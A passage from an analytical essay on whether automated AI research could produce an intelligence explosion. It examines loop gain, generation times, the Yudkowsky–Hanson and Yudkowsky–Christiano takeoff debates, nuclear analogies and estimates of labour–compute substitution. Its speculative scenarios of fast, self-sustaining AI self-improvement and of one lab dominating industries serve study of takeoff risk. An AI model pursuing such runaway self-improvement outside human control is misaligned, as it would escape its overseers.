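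For a laboratory with fixed chips, the downward adjustment matters most. All the historical data come from periods when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger experiments. Researchers may also have picked the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware, and these would run out if the hardware stopped growing. To account for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their range to roughly 0.5 to 2. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" but that nobody can be confident either way.

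That conclusion depends heavily on the upward adjustments, which are judgements, not measurements. Without them, halving the computer-vision figure of 1.4 gives 0.7, which is below the threshold. The downward adjustment is also fixed, because halving r is equivalent to holding s at 0.5, as when ρ = 0. If labour and compute are complements, the right correction grows as the number of automated researchers rises, so r may start above 1 and later fall below it.

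The data have other weaknesses, which the authors mostly acknowledge. The number of researchers is a rough proxy for research effort, since their average quality may have changed. Epoch measured the efficiency of training models, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on the efficiency of running them. And r must eventually fall to zero, when software reaches the limit physics sets for a given amount of hardware. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. They infer that the sooner AI research is automated, the more likely it is that r will still be above 1.

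### The threshold and the level of ability

It is tempting to assume that the loop takes off when AI reaches some recognisable level, such as matching a good human researcher. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that no such level need mark the threshold. Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, much like the number of new infections that each case of a disease causes. It has three ingredients:

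- the recursive gain, or how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research
- the share of this potential gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next model, which Burtsev calls operational closure
- the rate at which further progress becomes harder.

The reproduction number is the product of the first two ingredients divided by the third. If it is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. The loop gain has the same form, with λs in place of the first two ingredients and β in place of the third. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related condition.

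Because the number is a ratio, a very able AI can fall short of 1 if most of its ideas fail in testing or if progress has become very hard, while a weaker AI can exceed 1 in a well-organised laboratory when ideas are plentiful. In Burtsev's basic model, more money or staff speeds up progress without changing the number. Extra chips have the same effect at ρ = 0, but they do change the number when labour and compute are complements. At ρ = −0.2, the loop gain is 0.85 once software is 100 times better than at the start, and ten times as much experiment compute with the same labour would raise it to 1.16. Burtsev allows for this, since extra compute can strengthen the feedback or shorten the development cycle.

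In simulations, Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad human-level ability, halfway to an assumed limit on what current methods can achieve, and superintelligence four fifths of the way there. Without feedback, getting from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years. Feedback that never reaches the threshold shortens this to 53 years. If the number rises slightly above 1 and drops back well before AGI, it takes about 12 years. With the strongest feedback, it takes less than half a year.

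These figures are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to produce contrasting scenarios, since no direct measurements exist, and set the baseline so that AGI arrives in 2050. The simulations also assume that operational closure rises smoothly with ability. If people remained a severe bottleneck until AI took over the last of their tasks, closure could rise sharply at that point, and the threshold would coincide with a recognisable event. The argument therefore shows only that the threshold and such an event can occur at different times.

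Burtsev also extends the model to several laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement at the same laboratory and 0.4 times as much at the other. Neither laboratory would sustain an acceleration alone, but the two together would, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss a loop that runs through the whole industry.

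### The time each round takes

The model so far treats improvement as continuous, as if each small discovery immediately made every automated researcher better. In practice, a better training method helps only after someone has trained an AI system with it. Eth and Davidson thought the need to retrain would more likely delay an explosion than block one. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a laboratory could use a factor of three to shorten training and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger system. Successive training runs could then keep getting shorter.

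In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines what happens if rounds of the self-improvement loop cannot keep getting shorter indefinitely. He calls the length of a round the generation time. A vertical asymptote, where the curve reaches infinity at a fixed date, requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, because each round improves the software by a finite amount, however large. If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, so software cannot become infinitely good within the year.

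Progress can reach an asymptote only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. If successive rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, continuing this pattern forever takes two years in total. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, the total grows without limit, even though the rounds still shrink towards zero. Ord shows that even a fixed addition per round produces an asymptote when the rounds shrink fast enough, while no rate of improvement can produce one when they do not.

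Suppose the laboratory in the worked example, at ρ = 0, can change its growth rate only at the end of each round, and each round lasts one unit of time. After six units, when the continuous version becomes infinite, the laboratory's software is about 118,000 times better than at the start. Its growth is still accelerating, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time.

Ord therefore separates two kinds of growth that economic models often merge. In super-exponential growth, the growth rate keeps rising without limit. In singular growth, the curve also has a vertical asymptote, meaning it reaches infinity in a finite time. In the usual equation, where the speed of improvement is proportional to a power of A, any power above 1 produces both. Once the model accounts for the time the loop takes, super-exponential growth without an asymptote becomes the normal case. A loop gain above 1 can still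 sustain an acceleration, but it does not by itself imply an asymptote.

A minimum generation time would also limit the speed of an explosion. If each round multiplies ability by a constant factor, growth becomes exponential once the rounds cannot get any shorter. Ord finds this plausible and outlines a sequence in which progress is exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, becomes exponential again at a much faster machine speed, and finally levels off. Burtsev reaches a similar limit with a different argument. However much research effort a laboratory adds, it can multiply the effect of a small improvement by the reproduction number at most about once per cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a half-year cycle, the effect would grow by a factor of at most about 2.25 a year.

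Ord concludes that a measured return above the threshold over some range is evidence for an explosion but cannot confirm one, because whether growth has an asymptote depends on the whole future path. The same limit applies to measurements of all three laboratories in the worked example, even though only one of them ever approaches an asymptote.

### Yudkowsky's narrow window

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) argued that gradual change was improbable once AI improved itself. He compared ordinary progress to collecting the returns on a bond, and self-improvement to reinvesting them in more bonds. He expected such a feedback loop to either peter out or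 explode, and he called exploding going "FOOM". A takeoff slow enough for people to follow would need an "exactly right law of diminishing returns", and he saw no reason to expect one. The wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* names this argument.

The simplest version of the model supports him. If s, λ and β are all constant, steady exponential growth requires λs to equal β exactly. Any other value makes growth speed up or slow down forever, and two unrelated numbers are unlikely to be exactly equal. A commenter on the post objected that an exponential can have any growth rate, so growth doesn't have to hit a special value. The commenter is right about the rate, but this doesn't explain why growth would be exponential at all, which still requires λs to equal β.

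The window looks wider over any finite period. With β = 1/3, the growth rate after ten units of time is 1.5 times its starting value if the gain is 1.1, and three quarters of its starting value if the gain is 0.9. Neither resembles an explosion or a flat line, though software improves more than 5,000-fold even in the slower case. Software can also improve substantially while progress is petering out. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, making software about 30 times better in a little under a year.

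The argument is weaker still if s falls as labour grows. At ρ = −0.2, growth stays between 1 and 1.33 times its initial rate while software improves about 1,400-fold. The gain starts above 1 and gradually falls below it as compute becomes scarcer, so this path doesn't require an exactly right law of diminishing returns. Many other values of ρ and β would give a similarly gentle path. Such a loop would eventually slow down, as Yudkowsky says, but only after a long period of fairly steady progress. A minimum generation time could have a similar effect by turning explosive growth into exponential growth. People might also keep progress near the threshold. Eth and Davidson compare this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments tightened restrictions as infections rose and relaxed them as they fell.

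In the comments, Yudkowsky defended a slightly different claim, about speed. He wrote that, from a human perspective, an AI would be either so slow as to be bottlenecked or so fast as to explode, because human timescales are a small part of all possible ones. This would be persuasive if the speed of AI research were drawn at random. But as the commenter he was answering pointed out, people do the work at first, so the process starts on a human timescale. How long it stays there depends on the loop gain.

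Yudkowsky doubted that any mathematics could quantitatively predict the course of a takeoff, given the jumps, bottlenecks and lucky finds along the way, and he thought feedback would amplify even small irregularities. In a 2013 technical report for MIRI, he treated the returns on cognitive reinvestment (how much ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself) as an open question. The narrow-window argument assumes that those returns do not decline in a way that keeps the loop near its threshold.

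### Chain reactions and phase transitions

Yudkowsky's favourite analogy for AI self-improvement was a pile of uranium. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which escape from the pile while others split more atoms. The reaction dies out if each split causes fewer than one further split on average, and grows if it causes more than one. Adding uranium gives each neutron more atoms to hit, so it can push the pile past this threshold without changing how individual atoms split. Yudkowsky thought that an AI improving itself slowly might cross a similar threshold if it suddenly gained far more computing power.

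AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that the relevant jump in the nuclear analogy is in the reactivity of the pile. As the pile passes a critical mass, it goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive, and then reacts much faster than the people who assembled it can respond. People sometimes take the analogy to refer instead to the power of nuclear weapons, which were thousands of times more potent than earlier explosives.

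The loop gain closely resembles a reactor's multiplication factor. Both are ratios with a threshold at 1, and in both cases the time each cycle takes determines how fast an acceleration unfolds. *Why AI may not foom* describes how uranium releases some neutrons at once and others after a delay. The delayed neutrons make up less than 1% of the total, but just above the threshold the reaction cannot grow without them, which keeps the rise slow enough for operators to control. Long training runs could slow an AI loop in a similar way, unless the gain came mostly from improvements that take less time, such as better tools for an existing model.

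But splitting the first thousand atoms in a freshly assembled nuclear pile does not make the next thousand noticeably harder to split, whereas research uses up its easiest ideas as it goes. When compute is scarce, each multiplication of the research workforce also helps less than the last. The laboratory at ρ = −0.2 is more like a power reactor designed so that heat weakens the chain reaction. The reactor's power rises for a while and then levels off on its own.

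The comparison with physical phase transitions is looser. The growth rate of software can change as smoothly as the magnetism of iron, and it changes slowly near the threshold, as many materials do. In the model with β = 1/3, the growth rate takes 3 units of time to double when the gain is 1.5, and 15 units when the gain is 1.1. Burtsev concludes that a laboratory that has just crossed the threshold may seem only to be having a good year.

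The analogy misleads in other respects. Unlike water and iron, which settle into a new state at a given temperature, an AI loop above its threshold does not settle. A laboratory's own progress also changes its loop gain and can carry it back below 1, whereas someone outside the material controls the temperature. The boiling point of water at sea level is known in advance, but no instrument measures loop gain, and nobody knows at what level of ability it passes 1. Finally, iron loses its magnetism when it is heated again, but a laboratory whose gain falls below 1 keeps all the software it has built, which at ρ = −0.2 is already 32 times better than when the loop closed.

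## How returns to compensation decide the kind of transition

The three laboratories in the worked example began with AI doing all the research labour, but in real laboratories people still do some of the steps. As long as they do, a laboratory has to work around shortages of both people and chips, and closing the loop ends only the shortage of people. Falling returns to compensation therefore have two opposing effects.

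### The argument and its formula

The argument has five premises:

1. AI cannot yet supply some of the inputs to AI research, such as much of the judgement about which experiments to run.
2. Developers compensate for what AI cannot supply, for instance by running more experiments to make up for poor choices.
3. The returns to this compensation either fall as a laboratory does more of it or stay steady.
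4. Closing the loop removes the shortage of people but leaves shortages of chips, of time for training runs and of data from the outside world.
5. What happens next depends on the returns to compensating for the shortages that remain.

The loop gain can express all of this if we split s in two. Let p be the return to compensating for people, meaning the percentage gain in total research labour from making the automated steps 1% faster. Let c be the return to compensating for chips, which is what s stood for in the previous section. A 1% improvement in AI then raises research labour by p per cent and research input by p × c per cent, so

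loop gain = λ × p × c / β

Closing the loop raises p to 1, because no human step is left to compensate for. It does nothing to make c larger.

### Four cases

Suppose again that AI does nine of a project's ten steps 100 times faster than people do, and that closing the loop makes the tenth step equally fast. If returns to compensating for people fall steeply (ρ = −1), p is only 0.08 just before the loop closes, because the automated steps take only 8% of the project's time. If those returns are steady (ρ = 0), p is 0.9. For chips, ρ is 0 in the steady case and −0.4 in the falling case. The table keeps the illustrative values λ = 1, β = 1/3 and equal weights for labour and compute, and shows pace relative to a laboratory without AI.

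| Returns for people | Returns for chips | Pace before and after closure | Loop gain before and after closure | Kind of transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Steady | 3.0 → 10 | 0.12 → 1.5 | Step change and regime change together |
| Steady | Steady | 7.9 → 10 | 1.35 → 1.5 | Regime change that began before closure |
| Falling | Falling | 2.4 → 3.9 | 0.07 → 0.41 | Small step change, then a slowdown |
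| Steady | Falling | 3.7 → 3.9 | 0.43 → 0.41 | Neither |

The transition is most abrupt when the returns to adding people diminish but the returns to adding chips hold steady. In that case, with nine tenths of the work automated, research runs only three times as fast as it did without AI, and each improvement in AI barely speeds up the next. Automating the last tenth more than triples the pace and also raises the loop gain above 1. Extrapolating from the years of partial automation would therefore badly underestimate the progress that follows.

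If returns are steady for both, closing the loop raises the pace by about a quarter, as did each earlier step that AI took over. But the loop gain passed 1 much earlier, when AI took over the seventh step, and progress has been accelerating itself since then.

If returns to compensating for scarce chips diminish, closing the loop cannot start a self-sustaining acceleration in this example, whatever the returns for people. The jump in pace is also smaller. When returns for people diminish, closure multiplies the pace by 3.3 if returns for chips are steady, but by only 1.6 if they diminish too. Diminishing returns therefore make the transition sharper when the scarce input is people but less sharp when it is chips, so they can't be used to argue for or against a sudden transition without specifying the input.

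The laboratory with ρ = −0.4 in the previous section started with a loop gain of 1.5, but here the gain after closure is 0.41 because this laboratory has more labour relative to its chips. The earlier one closed its loop with labour and compute in balance, while this one already has 100 times its original labour, which has pushed c down from 0.5 to 0.14. A company that closes the loop early, with slow AI and plenty of chips, would therefore start with a higher loop gain than one that closes it late.

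Developers can also move people onto the steps that AI cannot do, instead of compensating for those steps. If budgets shifted as they do in Jones's model, the pace before closure in the most abrupt case would be 5.3 instead of 3.0, and closure would multiply it by 1.9 instead of 3.3. Moving staff makes the jump smaller only if they are good at the remaining step.

### Engelbart's tools

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson argued that the economy is already full of self-improvement loops. One kind of tool helps to improve another, which may in turn help to improve the first. On this view, AI joins a loop that closed long ago. Occasionally a set of tools improves together especially fast, but these bursts usually run out quickly. Hanson counted at most three in human history that substantially changed the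 growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson tested the idea of a runaway loop inside one organisation by imagining a company called UberTool. It would keep its best tools to itself and use them to make better ones until it could enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to augment human intellect. Engelbart's team built tools partly to build better tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. His tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools.

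Hanson thought that a few more key insights would not have saved the project, and doubted that even traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which a large community of builders and users usually accumulates. He asked why a small team of AI minds should succeed where UberTool would fail.

Yudkowsky answered in his post *Engelbart* of 26 November 2008 that the mouse made people more productive, but not much more productive at producing further gains. Suppose that handling text takes a fifth of a tool designer's time and that Engelbart's system makes it ten times faster. The designer then works about 1.2 times as fast. Making text handling ten times faster again would add only 2%, because the designer's thinking takes nearly all the remaining time.

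Engelbart's failure is what we would expect if returns to compensating for human thought fall steeply, but we can infer little from it about a loop in which machines also supply the thought. We can also infer little from the existence of a loop, because a loop can run for decades with a gain far below 1. Yudkowsky made a similar point when he proposed adding "recursivity" to Hanson's list of factors that let one competitor pull ahead. Recursivity is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term and saw no reason for AIs to have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

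Hanson's explanation identifies a shortage that could persist after the loop closes. If progress depends on what many users learn by using many tools, a laboratory cannot learn all of it by thinking harder in private. This seems a serious problem for a company that wants to take over other industries. It matters less for tools that serve AI research, since the automated researchers would be both builders and users.

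### Christiano's mediocre version

In the most abrupt of the four cases, AI suddenly goes from being unable to do the tenth step to doing it 100 times faster than people. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave reasons to doubt that anything like this will happen. He argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, and more generally that a somewhat worse version of any powerful system comes first and has a large impact of its own.

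In the ten-step project, gradual improvement would spread the jump over several stages. Suppose successive AI systems do the tenth step 2, 5, 20 and finally 100 times as fast as people. Even at ρ = −1, research labour rises from 9.2 times its original level to 17, 34, 71 and then 100. The total gain is the same as before, but no single system much more than doubles research labour. Falling returns for people still make the last step the most valuable one to improve, but they produce a sudden jump only if the improvement arrives all at once.

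Christiano expects a gradual arrival mainly because developers try to make AI useful. If some general ability is extremely valuable, they will accept a slow or expensive version as soon as they can get it. A common counterexample is that chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for being useful at technology, so their inability to build it shows little about a process that aims at usefulness from the start. He also thought technologies seldom depend on a "secret sauce", a decisive ingredient without which nothing works.

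Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He granted that some precursor always exists, but denied that a precursor with most of the technology must have most of the effect. For example, he argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. He considered AlphaGo a small innovation on earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in computer Go. He also thought the closeness of chimpanzees to humans shows that a small change to a design can open up many new abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

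In these examples, compensating for the missing piece achieves almost nothing. More practice at other tasks would not have taken a chimpanzee part of the way to the Moon, and a more powerful engine does not rescue an aircraft that its pilot cannot control. Judgement about experiments may be like that in AI research, or a laboratory with weak judgement may be able to make much of the same progress by running many more experiments. Current agents can do the engineering but choose hypotheses badly. This suggests that the pieces do arrive separately and in mediocre form, as Christiano expected, but it does not show how long the mediocre stage lasts.

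That duration is a weak point in the continuity argument, and Yudkowsky challenged it on this point. Mediocre self-improvement could precede great self-improvement by five years or by five days, and he suggested the gap might be a month, or even an hour. If the tenth step went from human speed to 100 times human speed within a month, the intermediate stages would exist, but no company or government could make much use of them.

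Yudkowsky also objected that a gradual change in AI can produce an abrupt change in a feedback loop. He wrote that there is a huge gap in behaviour between a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. That gap takes many generations to open. After 100 generations, a population of neutrons shrinks by about 10% at 0.999 and grows by about 10% at 1.001. After 10,000 generations, it has almost vanished at 0.999 and grown about 22,000-fold at 1.001. Neutron generations are so short that the gap still opens quickly. But if a round of AI development takes a month, 10,000 rounds take more than 800 years, and the multiplication factor will have changed long before then.

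So the neutron example supports a regime change but not a step change. Christiano's argument makes a step change less likely but leaves open whether the loop gain eventually passes 1. Both could be right, because they concern different senses of "phase transition".

### When the human share keeps shrinking

The four cases hold the human part of the work at one step in ten until closure. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead lets that part shrink steadily as AI improves. He starts by objecting to the idea that compensation is easy. Standard growth models measure all researchers in a single unit, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The same assumption also implies that enough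 copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

He therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. When AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The stock of chips and the number of people stay fixed. Efficiency multiplied by the stock of chips gives effective compute, which amounts to the number of automated researchers.

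Research then has two upper limits. It cannot exceed the combined workforce of people and automated researchers, and it cannot exceed a ceiling set by the human-only tasks:

ceiling = L / (human-only share)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, and σ, which is below 1, is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61, halving the human-only share multiplies the ceiling by about 5.9, because the same people concentrate on half as many tasks and those tasks hold back a smaller part of the whole.

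In the long run research can grow only as fast as the slower of two rates, the growth of effective compute and the rise of this ceiling. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

Dividing each left side by the right side gives the efficiency returns and the capability returns. The smaller of the two is the long-run loop gain.

If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI finishes its own tasks quickly, but the work is still held up by the tasks people do, which economists call a Baumol effect. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do more and more of the work, but the laboratory has to spread the same effective compute over more tasks, so it has too few automated researchers for the jobs AI has taken over.

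Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent growth rates, measured in log points per year (a rate of 0.69 means doubling in a year). In his baseline, efficiency grows at 0.92 and research staff at 0.86, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Returns to capability take more steps to estimate, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon has been growing at 1.93 log points a year, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. On these figures, software alone shrinks the human-only share at about 1.16 log points a year. Dividing that rate by 0.86 and by 1 − σ gives capability returns of about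 3.45.

Both numbers are above 1, so the baseline case accelerates. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the required factor of 2. It also multiplies the human-only ceiling by about 11, far more than the loop requires. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the smaller return in 80% of the draws, which he considers the more robust result.

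In the model, acceleration can sustain itself even though the loop never closes. The human-only share never reaches zero, but it can shrink fast enough that it doesn't stop the acceleration, as a fixed human bottleneck eventually would. Since no last piece completes the loop, there is also no step change.

This depends on μ staying constant. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But deciding which of two projects gets the chips may take a research director five minutes and still be one of the last tasks AI learns to do well. If AI can't take over some of these decisions, the human-only share stops shrinking, and the laboratory is back to nine automated steps and one slow one. The model also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task, so it may understate what very good judgement could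 achieve.

### The shortages that remain

Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs automated researchers but not the compute used for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The omission could reverse his baseline result. If experiments had the same weight as labour at ρ = 0, and if experiment compute had grown as fast as research staff over the period he studied, the efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.54. The capability returns would fall to about 1.7, still above the threshold. We therefore can't infer how well AI can substitute for experiment compute from how well it can substitute for researchers.

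Tadepalli holds the stock of chips fixed because he thinks chips are unlikely to join the loop on the short timescales of a software explosion. That seems reasonable for an acceleration lasting months. Over several years, however, better AI could earn the money to buy more chips and help design faster ones. The growing supply would lift the limits in the two cases where returns for chips fall, and progress could continue at a pace limited by chip production.

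A lack of time is harder to compensate for. Suppose a new model takes 20 weeks of research and then a six-week training run. If closing the loop makes the research 100 times faster, the cycle shrinks from 26 weeks to 6.2. A further hundredfold speed-up in research would shorten it by only another 3%. To go much faster, the laboratory would have to shorten the training runs.

Data from the outside world can take longer still. Yudkowsky himself argued in his comments on Christiano's essay that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would do little good, because design is no longer the main obstacle to getting vaccines to people. He used the example to explain why weaker AI might leave the economy largely unchanged before a takeoff. In effect, he expected returns to compensation to fall steeply in medicine and construction but stay high inside an AI laboratory. This is possible because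 a laboratory can test most changes to an AI model without patients or building permits, but his forecast then depends on how much AI research needs from outside the laboratory.

Steady returns to compensating for every remaining shortage would not guarantee a regime change, because ideas could still get harder to find too quickly. Falling returns are more decisive, because a single shortage can be enough to bring the loop gain below 1. This will eventually happen if returns to compensating for scarce chips fall towards zero, even if a laboratory can compensate freely for scarce data and slow training.

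## Estimates of how far research effort can replace computing power and data

The returns to compensating for scarce chips eventually fall towards zero if the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute (σ) is below 1, but not if it is 1 or higher. Estimates of σ so far come from AI companies' purchases and from comparisons with other industries.

### Inferring σ from prices and spending

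Economists usually infer σ from how buyers respond to prices. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour. If chips can easily do the work of researchers, a company looking for the cheapest mix will buy far more compute per researcher. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, the company will leave the ratio alone. Under a CES function the relationship is

ln(compute / labour) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

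If the price of compute falls tenfold relative to that of researchers, the company uses 10^σ times as much compute per researcher, which is about 5 times as much at σ = 0.7, 10 times at σ = 1 and 100 times at σ = 2. The share of its budget that it spends on compute rises if σ is above 1, stays the same if σ is 1 and falls if σ is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted this equation to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They counted only human labour because they assumed that AI contributed little to research before 2025.

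AI companies publish little of the data the equation requires. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other staff. They estimated wages from financial statements, job postings and salary websites, and guessed which chips each company rented each year. Their weakest data are for research compute. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

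*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio stayed the same, because the error changes only the constant in the equation. But if companies shifted compute between experiments and final training over the decade, the estimate could be far off.

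In the baseline version σ is 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. In a second version, which measures compute by the number of large experiments it can pay for, σ is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers without extra experiments add nothing. Whitfill and Wu also varied the sample and the method:

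| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as similar throughout, but 2.58 is above 1, which indicates substitutes, while 0.89 is below 1, which indicates complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it is also compatible with complements. The case for easy substitution is therefore weaker than the main estimate suggests.

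A σ slightly below 1 would still allow a long acceleration. If σ were 0.89, loop gain for the laboratory in the worked example (λ = 1, β = 1/3, equal weights) would stay above 1 until software was more than 300 times better.

### Why one assumption reverses the result

The second version assumes that researchers need "frontier experiments", tests close in size to the company's largest training runs. The number they can run is research compute divided by the compute of a full training run, multiplied by x, the factor by which they can shrink a test and still trust the result. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, x is 1,000.

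This changes the direction in which prices moved. If a unit of compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, a frontier experiment costs 100 times as much as before. Over the decade, compute took a growing share of the companies' spending and wages a shrinking share. If compute was getting cheaper, this shift suggests that compute and labor are substitutes, because the companies were moving towards the cheaper input. But the same shift is consistent with complements if the cost of experiments was rising faster than wages, since the companies would have had to pay more for something they could not do without.

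Whitfill and Wu see a case for both versions of the equation. The baseline has better data. But adding the size of training runs changes σ greatly, which it should not do if raw compute is the right input.

That test is less informative than it seems. Since research compute is always a third of training compute in their data, adding training compute puts the same series on both sides of the equation, which would probably change the estimate even if the baseline were correct. They acknowledge that the fixed ratio also keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in the data. The second estimate measures how headcounts changed as training runs grew, using no data on how many large experiments anyone ran.

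Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They say it is unclear whether larger training runs increase the need for experiment compute, the assumption on which the two versions differ. They also found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI systems for research. This gap matters more each year, because the question is how far the labour of those systems can replace chips.

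### Epoch's case for an early compute bottleneck

Before this study appeared, Epoch AI had argued in a blog post, which Forethought quotes, that a shortage of chips would soon end a software explosion. Epoch said it knew of no good estimate for AI research, but thought that expectations about AI should reflect the fact that inputs elsewhere in the economy are often complements. As an example, it cited Oberfield and Raval (2014), who estimated a σ of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch considered this low enough for a "software-only singularity" to fizzle out before software became ten times more efficient. In the worked example, the loop gain at ρ = −0.4, which is roughly equivalent to σ = 0.7, also falls to 1 well before that point.

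The economic estimates in Forethought's note are all below 1, ranging from about 0.45 to 0.87, so manufacturing is not an unusual case.

There is also reason to expect AI research to resemble the rest of the economy, because researchers have to test a change to a model to find out whether it helps. A huge automated workforce could design better tests and run fewer wasted ones, but only until the tests were about as good as they could be. After that, each discovery would need more tests than the last, because the easy ideas would be gone, and the same chips could run only a limited number. Better algorithms would not get around this limit if the tests that matter are near the size of the largest model. An algorithm that halves the compute a test needs also lets the laboratory train a better full-sized model with the same compute, and the next test has to match the better model.

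Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and assume that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, with no contribution from labour. With chips fixed, this makes the loop gain zero, however many automated researchers there are. They chose the assumption because it is plausible and simplifies the forecast, so it illustrates an extreme form of the compute view but isn't evidence for it.

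### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson argues the opposing case in Forethought's note. He thinks manufacturing is a poor guide, partly because most estimates cover short periods. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has nowhere to put them, but over the years it can reorganise around them. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is why σ looks close to 1 over the long run. Davidson adds that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a laboratory within days or weeks.

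Estimates from manufacturing also measure the effect of having more workers rather than better ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but it seems unlikely that better staff would make that much difference in a washing machine factory with the same equipment.

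Davidson lists several ways to get more out of a fixed supply of chips. Researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them better, stop unpromising ones early and make every layer of the software more efficient. They could also work on improvements that need few compute-heavy experiments, such as the tools and instructions used with a finished model. A laboratory needs only one of these approaches to keep working. A σ of 0.7 implies that even unlimited superintelligent researchers would make progress less than ten times faster with today's chips, which Davidson finds implausible. His judgment is an intuition, though he formed it partly by talking to people who do the work.

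*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments and expresses the skill as a compute multiplier, in effect the extra computing power that better choices are worth. Since OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. One set of parameters in the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the course of AI takeoff, had assumed about 8 points per doubling. With 4.6 instead, the share of simulations in which better choices alone produce ever-faster doublings of research speed rose from 51% to 88%. The 88% figure assumes that the recent rate continues for the whole forecast, although the rate already changed once, at GPT-5.2.

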